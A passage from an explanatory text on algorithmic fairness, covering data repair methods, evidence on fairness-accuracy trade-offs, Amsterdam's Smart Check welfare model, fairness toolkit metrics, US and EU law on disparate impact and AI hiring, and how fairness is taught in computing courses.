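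Suppose our lender treats its scores as a feature and repairs them this way, ranking people with tied scores at random. In each group, the top 300 keep 0.8 and the bottom 400 keep 0.2. The 300 in between get 0.5, although they all started at 0.8 in A and at 0.2 in B. The lender approves only people above 0.5, so it now approves 300 in each group. This equalizes approval rates by rejecting 300 more people in A, which helps nobody in B.

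Feldman and colleagues expected repair to reduce accuracy, so they also offer partial repair, which moves each score only part of the way. Moving the scores halfway would give the middle 300 a score of 0.65 in A and 0.35 in B, and the lender would make its original decisions again.

*Through the Data Management Lens* notes that Feldman and colleagues' method, as implemented, changes both the data the classifier learns from and the data it is used on. The lender would have to ask new applicants for their group and adjust their scores based on it, which looks like disparate treatment. With reweighing or relabelling, the lender needs this information only for past borrowers.

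### Does repair cost accuracy?

Kamiran and Calders describe a trade-off in which less discrimination generally means less accuracy. In their experiments, relabelling and resampling borderline cases reduced discrimination effectively with little loss of accuracy. They tested on unmodified data, which is normally good practice. But if the original labels were discriminatory, their accuracy figures measure how well the classifier reproduces that discrimination.

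Blum and Stangl instead measure accuracy against the truth, and get a different answer. In the example of the biased managers, suppose again that each group of 1,000 has 500 able people, and that the application form shows exactly who they are. This time the managers recognised all 500 in A but only 200 in B, and rated the other 300 unsuitable. A model that can tell the groups apart learns that managers approved only 40% of the people in B with good forms, so it rejects all of them.

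The analyst can repair this by counting each of B's 200 good ratings four times, which makes good and bad ratings equally common in B, as they are in A. The share of good ratings among B's able applicants rises to 73%, and the model selects all 500 of them. Its accuracy in B falls from 80% to 70% when measured against the managers' ratings, but rises from 50% to 100% when measured against who can actually do the job.

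Reweighting stops working when two kinds of bias cancel out in a group's rate of good ratings. In Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of the people in each of two groups, A and B, are able. Managers give bad ratings to half of the able people in B, and two-thirds of the unsuitable people in B are missing from the data. If B started with 1,000 people, the data contain 500 of them, of whom 125 have good ratings. This is the same rate as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of B's able people still have bad ratings, and if the managers had given bad ratings to a few more, the model would reject all the able people in B.

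Requiring equal opportunity during training can solve even this problem. If managers overlook able people in group B at random, the ones they recognise are a random sample of the group's able people, so the true positive rate calculated from the biased ratings is still accurate. Blum and Stangl prove that the requirement recovers the best classifier if group A is large enough and the true labels are not too noisy. Demographic parity does not recover it in their model. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data if the most accurate classifier is fair and robust.

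All this assumes that the groups have equal base rates and that the bias affects members of B at random. If managers overlooked mainly able mothers, for example, the ones they recognised would not be a representative sample. In the loan example, the labels are correct and the base rates really differ, so there is no lost accuracy to recover.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making predictions fairer barely reduced accuracy in four practical problems. One was choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach to keep them out of jail. The others were prioritising housing inspections in San José, finding students in El Salvador likely to drop out, and identifying school fundraising projects likely to fail. Before any adjustment, some groups' true positive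 rates were between 50% and 250% higher than others'. Equalising these rates changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any problem.

They adjusted thresholds rather than repairing the data, so the result doesn't show that data can be repaired without a trade-off. Scarcity probably also contributed to the result. El Salvador's education ministry could help only about 10,000 of roughly 300,000 students, and with so few places, each group has plenty of high-risk students to choose from. Likewise, equal opportunity costs our lender nothing when it makes only 100 loans, but it costs a lot when the lender can lend to all 900 people who score 0.8.

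### Repair compared with adjusting thresholds

Lamba and colleagues compared methods on the same four problems. They tried deleting the protected attribute, six ways of resampling, a constraint during training, and separate thresholds set after training. The constraint makes the learning algorithm minimise its errors while keeping the gap between groups below a set limit. Only the approaches with separate thresholds removed the disparities consistently. Deleting the attribute narrowed the gap in two problems, had no effect on housing inspections, and made the outreach model slightly less fair.

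Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran a much larger test, with 11,000 models on six datasets. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to threshold adjustment because rival methods often started with a better underlying model and were allowed to leave some gap in error rates, while threshold adjustment had to remove it entirely.

To correct for this, they took every finished model, including the ones trained to be fair, and set the threshold for each group to make the model as accurate as possible, a step they call "unprocessing". They then picked the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to keep the gap in error rates between groups within each permitted limit. At every level of fairness, the result matched or beat all the other models. The data-repair methods did poorly. One of them, which rewrites people's features to hide their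 group, reduced the gap only with a large loss of accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt tested only two data-repair methods, and neither was reweighing or relabelling. They also judged every method by equalized odds, while many repairs aim at equal selection rates. On two of the five census tasks, the most accurate starting model had been trained on repaired data. Repair can therefore help produce good scores even if thresholds are adjusted afterwards to balance error rates.

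Still, one would expect this result from the loan example, where reweighing acted like thresholds of 0.59 and 0.41 that nobody had chosen and that failed to equalise anything. An analyst who sets thresholds directly can choose the values needed. Wilms and Heitz's proof about group-specific thresholds supports the same conclusion.

The 2026 evaluations described earlier limit this conclusion, since adjusting thresholds can widen a small gap, and Tan and colleagues' best method for images changes the training data. The case for adjusting thresholds is therefore strongest for tabular records with a large gap. Adjusting them also requires permission to use each applicant's group, so a lender without that permission has good reason to try reweighing.

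### Results that depend on the dataset

Most of the evidence for data repair comes from a few old datasets. The most popular is Adult, which contains records of 48,842 people from a 1994 American census survey. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult. Feldman and colleagues also tested their repair on it.

The $50,000 cut-off makes Adult unusual. In 1994 about 24% of Americans earned that much, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A rule that predicts "no" for everybody is right about almost nine in ten people in both groups. An ordinary model is 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models are usually less accurate for disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off to around $25,000, close to the median income, achieving demographic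 parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more. Researchers who used only the $50,000 cut-off would have underestimated how much accuracy a model loses by meeting these criteria.

Ding and colleagues built replacements from a larger census survey and released them in a software package called Folktables. It covers five tasks, including predicting income, employment and health insurance, for every state and for the years 2014 to 2018. On the national income task, they compared two methods meant to equalize selection rates for White and Black people. One set a separate threshold for each group, and the other was the feature-rewriting method that Cruz and Hardt later tested.

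| | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| Rewritten features | 78.7% | 16.6 points |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points |

Rewriting the features reduced accuracy more than separate thresholds did and left nearly the whole gap in place. It reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. A model adjusted for equal selection rates in one state often had unequal rates in another, in unpredictable ways. The year mattered less than the state, and models adjusted on 2014 data still had nearly equal selection rates in 2018.

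The old datasets remain in use. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes Adult, COMPAS and a set of German credit records as the field's de facto benchmarks, and uses all three in its experiments despite their known problems. Cruz and Hardt refused to use COMPAS because of errors in how its data were gathered, and the German records because they cover only 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975.

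### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam provides a rare test of reweighing on real decisions. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers had previously chosen which applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigations burden even people who have done nothing wrong, because officials can demand bank statements and visit homes. Guo and Geiger (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, and Lighthouse Reports analyses the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

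The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, age and nationality. The label recorded whether an application had been worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was open to interpretation. A positive result is bad for the applicant, as with COMPAS.

For its measure of fairness, the city took the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

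| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. The city also tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, which its staff then reinvestigated without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who, unlike the model, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

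The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. In the repeated test, the share of people wrongly flagged was almost the same in both groups. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that the model judged applications better than staff did.

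The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city in March 2022 to stop the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighing by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background.

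In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected.

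The extra investigations are the easier failure to explain. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If 7% of new applicants really needed investigation, and the past cases differed from them only in this proportion, an applicant who scored 0.56, the model's threshold, would have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. The city could have corrected for this by weighting the sample or, as Lighthouse Reports suggests, by raising the threshold.

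The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights had balanced the groups in one set of applications, but they were not guaranteed to balance them in the next. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) reports a similar weakness in relabelling, which overcorrected at some acceptance rates and produced reverse discrimination. Some of the change could also be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap that large would arise about 15% of the time without any bias.

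Reweighing did what Amsterdam wanted in the first test, so the city's experience doesn't show that the method never works. But it does show that a successful test on old cases is weak evidence about new ones. De Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. More data would have helped to separate bias from chance, but applicants would have suffered from the model's wrong flags in the meantime.

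### Keeping records of the data and of people's groups

An analyst who wants to repair a dataset needs to know where it came from. The Adult dataset's documentation gives its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several products. Ding and colleagues had to search more than 400 survey variables for matches to its 15 columns. They matched 13 exactly and one very closely, but never identified the last, a statistical weight.

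They published a datasheet with their own data to spare others this work. Gebru and colleagues had proposed datasheets in 2018 as a standard record of why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Users of Amsterdam's training cases could have learned from a datasheet that the cases came only from past investigations and that the labels were partly subjective. Better records would also have helped outsiders check the work. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its own split of the data into training and test cases.

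Even with good documentation, an analyst needs the protected attribute itself to calculate the weights for reweighing and to check whether they worked. The German credit records, for example, can't be used to study sex discrimination because coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex. Amsterdam kept nationality out of the model but stored it separately, and could therefore test for bias.

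The city did not check whether the model treated parents differently, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people and that reweighing by nationality had widened the gap. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by gender or citizenship. None of the eight combined two attributes, so the totals can't be used to tell whether de Zwart was right to worry about migrant women. Someone with lawful access to the individual records would have to test for that group.

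## Choosing and defending a criterion at work

Unlike Amsterdam, many companies have no records of their customers' race or disability because they never asked. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people from commercial product teams and surveyed 267 practitioners. Many interviewees had only coarse or indirect information about people's demographic groups, such as where customers lived.

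Using a stand-in for group membership can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose our lender doesn't know anyone's group and compares the north of the city, where 80% of group A live, with the south, where 80% of group B live. If address has no effect on approval within either group, the lender approves 54% of northerners and 36% of southerners. It measures a gap of 18 percentage points, when the gap between A and B is 30. A lender that knew the 80% figure could recover the true gap by dividing 18 by 0.6, but this fails if address itself affects approval, as it does when a lender redlines.

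### What practitioners report

Teams that have the data still find it hard to pick a metric. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams struggled to choose performance metrics and to decide which groups to compare. They had little contact with the people their systems would affect, and commercial pressure led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

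Many teams use a toolkit, a free software library that calculates fairness metrics. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and found that toolkits could improve their practice or make it worse. A developer using a toolkit may look for a gap that would otherwise go unnoticed, but may also come to believe that the metrics it includes are the only ones that matter.

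People who find a fairness problem don't necessarily have the power to fix it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed 25 people who worked on responsible AI. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethical problems in companies organised around product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, who thought it could formalise the ad hoc efforts of a few committed individuals. A checklist helps an engineer raise a concern, but the engineer can use it to delay a release only if a manager has agreed to that beforehand.

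More recent interviews suggest that little has changed. For *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 practitioners who build recommender systems. The practitioners relied more on intuitive metrics than on academic ones, and had to work within limits set by their managers and by legal and compliance staff. All these studies have small samples, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens. The samples also come largely from technology companies, and banks and city governments may well have different problems.

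### What the toolkits calculate

Two of the best-known toolkits are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018. Both compare a finished classifier's decisions across groups and include methods for changing the classifier. AI Fairness 360 offers reweighing, the feature repair of Feldman and colleagues, and the threshold adjustment of Hardt and colleagues.

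Both can report the gap in selection rates as a difference or a ratio. For error rates, they often reduce several numbers to one, and they do it in different ways. For our lender, the results are:

| Function | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds difference (Fairlearn) | The larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 0.23 |
| Equalized odds ratio (Fairlearn) | The smaller of the ratios of true and false positive rates | 0.35 |
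| Average odds difference (AI Fairness 360) | The average of the two gaps, B minus A | −0.20 |

Of Fairlearn's two summaries of equalized odds, the difference of 0.23 comes from applicants who would repay, while the ratio of 0.35 comes from applicants who would default. The average in AI Fairness 360 can hide gaps because they can cancel. If a lender's approval rate were 20 points lower for B's good borrowers than for A's, and 20 points higher for B's bad borrowers than for A's, the average would be zero, although the lender is worse at judging B in both respects. The toolkit also has a version that ignores the signs. A team should therefore look at the separate rates before it reports a summary.

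A summary can also depend on very few people. Fairlearn illustrates its functions with 18 made-up cases in three groups, where the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value. That result depends on three cases. The model selected both people without the outcome in one group and did not select the only such person in another.

Checking more groups also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. Fairlearn recommends statistical corrections for this. It also recommends considering construct validity, which means whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a manager's rating may not measure ability, and equal selection rates may not measure fairness. The software cannot settle either question. In AI Fairness 360, the user even has to declare which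 group is privileged and which outcome is favourable.

### Four questions to settle before choosing

The arguments for and against each criterion suggest an order in which a team could make its choice:

1. **What is the decision?** The team should write down what happens to people who are selected, how many places there are, and what the organisation would do without a classifier. An interview, a loan and a fraud investigation call for different criteria even if the same software scores all three.
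2. **Can the labels be trusted?** If they record other people's judgments, the team should look for a better label first, as the researchers did in the health study. If there isn't one, it should monitor selection rates, because error rates and calibration would only measure agreement with the old judgments.
3. **Who bears each error?** If refusal does the most harm, the team should compare true positive rates. If selection does the most harm, as in sentencing, it should compare false positive rates. If the organisation and the person want the same thing, as in medical screening, a single threshold on accurate scores is hard to beat.
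4. **What does the law allow?** The team needs to know whether it may collect people's group membership, whether it may test with it, and whether it may use it in decisions.

If the labels are good enough, the team should also compare base rates. Bargh and colleagues recommend this before relying on equal selection rates, since large differences in base rates make that criterion conflict with equalized odds.

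For our lender, the labels are sound for approved applicants and missing for everyone else. A wrongful refusal denies a good borrower a loan, but a default harms the borrower as well as the lender. American law makes separate thresholds for A and B risky. These are reasons to keep one threshold, approve a few low-scoring applicants at random to estimate the true positive rates, and spend money on better information about group B. In the version where 300 people in B have no credit history, that information would help good borrowers more than any change to the thresholds.

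An employer that has only its managers' ratings to test against would choose a different criterion. It can't trust a calibration test, and an interview does an unsuitable candidate very little harm, so it has good reason to monitor selection rates and to interview more widely when they differ between groups.

In either case, the team should decide how large a gap would stop a release, and name the person who can stop it, before seeing the results. Otherwise the team can easily find a metric that the finished model happens to pass.

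### Disparate impact in American law

The fourth question has become harder to answer in the United States. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court read disparate-impact liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The Court made such cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), partly by leaving the burden of persuasion with the worker throughout. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute.

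A claim now has three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. For a hiring classifier, the alternative might be a different label or set of features, so a record of the models a team tried and rejected could help either side.

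In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes with federal funding.

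The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) went further on 9 June, concluding that the statute is constitutional only if courts read it narrowly, as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related. The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works just as well, taking its cost into account.

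These limits would matter a great deal to Kleinberg and colleagues' imagined property firm, whose model disadvantaged women by predicting first-year sales. First-year sales are clearly related to the job, so the firm could lose only if someone proved that predicting two-year sales would be equally effective, and the small extra cost of doing so might defeat the claim.

The opinion has not changed the statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

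The EEOC is nevertheless withdrawing its own guidance. In July it planned to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027. By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. On 28 October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat arrest and conviction records.

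Employers may not gain much from this. They can still be sued, but they have lost the official Guidelines, which, as the National Law Review points out, gave them an accepted method for proving that a test was related to the job.

Two further proposals would reduce the data available for checking classifiers. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July to propose ending annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. The EEOC argued that it doesn't need the reports to enforce the law and that they burden employers. The reports cover a company's employees but not the applicants it rejected, so they are of limited use for auditing a hiring model. A less publicised proposal matters more for such audits, because it would end the duty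 to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an employer can't calculate a selection rate for each group.

### Should effects alone create liability?

The best argument against disparate-impact liability is that the threat of it pushes employers towards decisions based on race. After white candidates did better than others on a promotion exam for firefighters, New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers everywhere face this pressure, because nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another.

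The loan example supports this argument if we imagine the four-fifths rule applied to lenders. The cheapest way for our lender to pass is to approve 180 more people who score 0.2, all from group B, at an expected cost of 108 units. To pass with one standard for everyone, it would have to approve about 47% of the people who score 0.2, at an expected cost of about 313 units. A lender under pressure to improve its ratio would therefore save money by using a double standard.

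The best opposing argument is that looking for intent misses much of the discrimination classifiers cause. The model that copied biased managers' ratings passed over half the able people in one group, though its builders may have meant no harm. Even when someone means harm, intent is hard to prove. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that *Griggs* carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the trial court found no discriminatory purpose, so Duke Power would have won under a rule that required proof of intent. Supporters of liability for effects can add that Congress endorsed it in 1991, and that an employer has a defence if its test predicts performance.

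Much of the dispute depends on whether an employer can shrink a gap without treating groups differently, and often it can. In the health study, a new label applied to every patient nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-ranked group. Liability for effects gives companies a reason to look for changes like this, which aren't open to the objection about double standards. That objection is much stronger when the scores are accurate, the label is sound and only separate thresholds for each group would close the gap.

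The Office of Legal Counsel's position makes the first kind of change riskier than it should be. Under that position, even a neutral-looking step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. But an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect also counts as a sign of discrimination. An employer could therefore be accused of discrimination for adopting the alternative because of its racial effect, or for refusing it. The safest course is to adopt a label because it measures the right thing, as illness measures the need for care better than cost does, and to record that reason at the time.

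### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose programs screen job applicants for other companies. Mobley and three later plaintiffs allege that the programs discriminated against them and similar applicants. The claims now cover race, sex, age and disability.

Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether it could be liable. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to it. A company that sells a classifier may therefore share responsibility with the company that uses it.

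In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The trial judge, Rita Lin, disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

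Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin let the claims under California law go ahead even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from California. She also kept a disability claim based on proxies, such as signs of medical leave. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, so the dismissal does not show that the claim was weak.

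Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously. Leaving out protected traits is a weak answer to a claim about proxies. Good test results would be a stronger answer, but the plaintiffs may not get to see them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that on 29 May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected data that Workday's lawyers had curated.

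That decision may encourage companies to test, since they don't have to fear that the results will be used against them. It also undermines Kleinberg and colleagues' hope that algorithms would make discrimination easier to uncover. The National Law Review advises employers to run such analyses through their lawyers, and a data scientist who works this way may be unable to publish the results or even share them widely inside the company. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

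### Audits and state laws

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate, for sex, race and combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

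The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had our lender's ratio of 0.5 would have to publish that ratio but could keep using the tool. The audit also compares only selection rates, so it can't distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one applied to groups with different base rates.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible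 violations among the same companies.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before it took effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law requires companies to tell people when automated tools have shaped an important decision about them. People who get an unfavourable decision can correct wrong information and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider. EPIC, a privacy organisation critical of the change, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many businesses are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by x.AI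 could delay it.

Rights like these help a person whose file contains a mistake, but they would do little for the 140 good borrowers in group B whom our lender refused, because their files are correct. None of them could discover from their own case that the lender approves group A at twice the rate of group B.

Other states still hold employers liable for discriminatory effects. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment rules have covered automated decision systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the related data for four years. A company that hires across the country therefore can't safely stop testing for discriminatory effects just because federal enforcement has weakened.

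### Europe's data rules

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates how companies build high-risk systems, which include most tools for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to use suitably representative data, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. It doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, so a provider would still have to work through the first three questions above.

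These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before that date. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Europe's older rules on direct and indirect discrimination apply in the meantime.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which include race, religion and health but not sex or age. Under a new Article 4a, whose text appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions: synthetic or anonymised data must be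 inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must secure the sensitive data, limit their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The permission also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them.

This removes one obstacle that practitioners have complained about since 2019, but permission to use data on race does not help a company that never collected any. The duty to delete the data could also make later bias harder to detect. Amsterdam's reweighted model passed its first test, then became biased in the opposite direction during the pilot. A provider that had deleted its data after the first test would have had to collect it again to discover this.

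### When a language model does the screening

An employer can now screen applications without training a classifier, by giving a general-purpose language model a CV and a job description and asking for a score or a recommendation. The same metrics apply, because selection rates and error rates depend only on the decisions and the outcomes. New York's audit covers any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation for these purposes. The definition in Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is similarly broad and includes rankings and scores that guide a decision about a person.

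The remedies are harder to apply to a rented model, because the employer can't reweight its training data and may not know what the data contained. A score of 7 out of 10 is also not a probability, so the employer would have to collect outcomes to learn whether a 7 corresponds to the same outcome rate in each group.

Researchers have mostly tested hiring models by changing only the name on an application. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this with applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, and found moderate differences by race and gender in several models' assessments. The method is cheap and isolates the effect of the name. But a model could pass this test and still penalise gaps in employment, which may indicate illness, so an employer also needs to compare selection rates between groups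 of its real applicants.

Teams can rely on few ready-made tests. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who check systems built on language models for stereotyping and similar harms. The practitioners often couldn't use the published tests, some of which didn't measure what they needed. An employer that writes its own test will have to repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt, since either change can alter who gets an interview.

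## How much fairness to teach: the positions

A data scientist choosing a fairness criterion for a lending or hiring model needs to know what each criterion measures, which ones conflict and whether the labels are reliable. Universities have often left these topics to a separate ethics course. Many teachers now want them in technical degrees, but disagree about how much time to spend and what to teach. Others would rather teach less of the subject.

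### Short modules inside technical courses

The smallest change is to add a little ethics to courses that students already take, an approach known as embedded ethics. The best-known example is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which Barbara Grosz and colleagues described in 2019. Philosophers and computer scientists there jointly design short modules for existing courses. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, explains that the programme responded to a growing view that students did not reliably apply what they learned in a separate ethics course to their technical work.

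A machine learning course is an easy place to start teaching fairness, because its students already learn to calculate precision and true positive rates. An instructor could hand out the two tables from the loan example and have the class calculate both measures for each group. Within 15 minutes, the students would find that the two groups have equal precision but different true positive rates.

Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues argued in 2019 for teaching ethics within machine learning courses. At Smith College, Baumer and colleagues put ethics modules into five courses of a statistics and data science major, so that students would study the subject several times before they graduate.

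Dougherty wants to extend the idea to the theory of computation, the mathematical study of which problems computers can solve and how efficiently. Harvard's programme had no module for such a course in its first seven academic years. One of Dougherty's examples is Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can check every possible program for a given kind of behaviour. So nobody can write a tool that determines, for every program, whether an applicant's group ever changes the output, though auditors can still check many particular programs. After the proof, the instructor would spend ten to fifteen minutes asking which products on the market are advertised as doing something of this kind.

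Dougherty's other main example is the reduction, a way to turn one problem into another so that solving the second also solves the first. A company that deploys a hiring classifier is in effect claiming that hiring reduces to classification. Dougherty would have students add a short commentary to their usual reduction exercises, which would take no class time. The commentary would name a real system that depends on the reduction and one thing the reduction leaves out. For our lender, a student might write that reducing lending to predicting repayment leaves out the harm a default does to the borrower.

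Modules in required courses have the great advantage of reaching students who would never sign up for an ethics course, but they are very short. A class can discover in 15 minutes that the lender's error rates differ, but it would need much longer to work out whether the labels are sound, who bears each kind of error and what the law allows. Dougherty also wants at least one graded ethics question per term, marked on the quality of the reasoning, since students who see no value in the exercise may otherwise write what the marking scheme rewards. Dougherty acknowledges that the proposal rests on argument and that nobody has yet tested it in theory courses.

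### A full technical course

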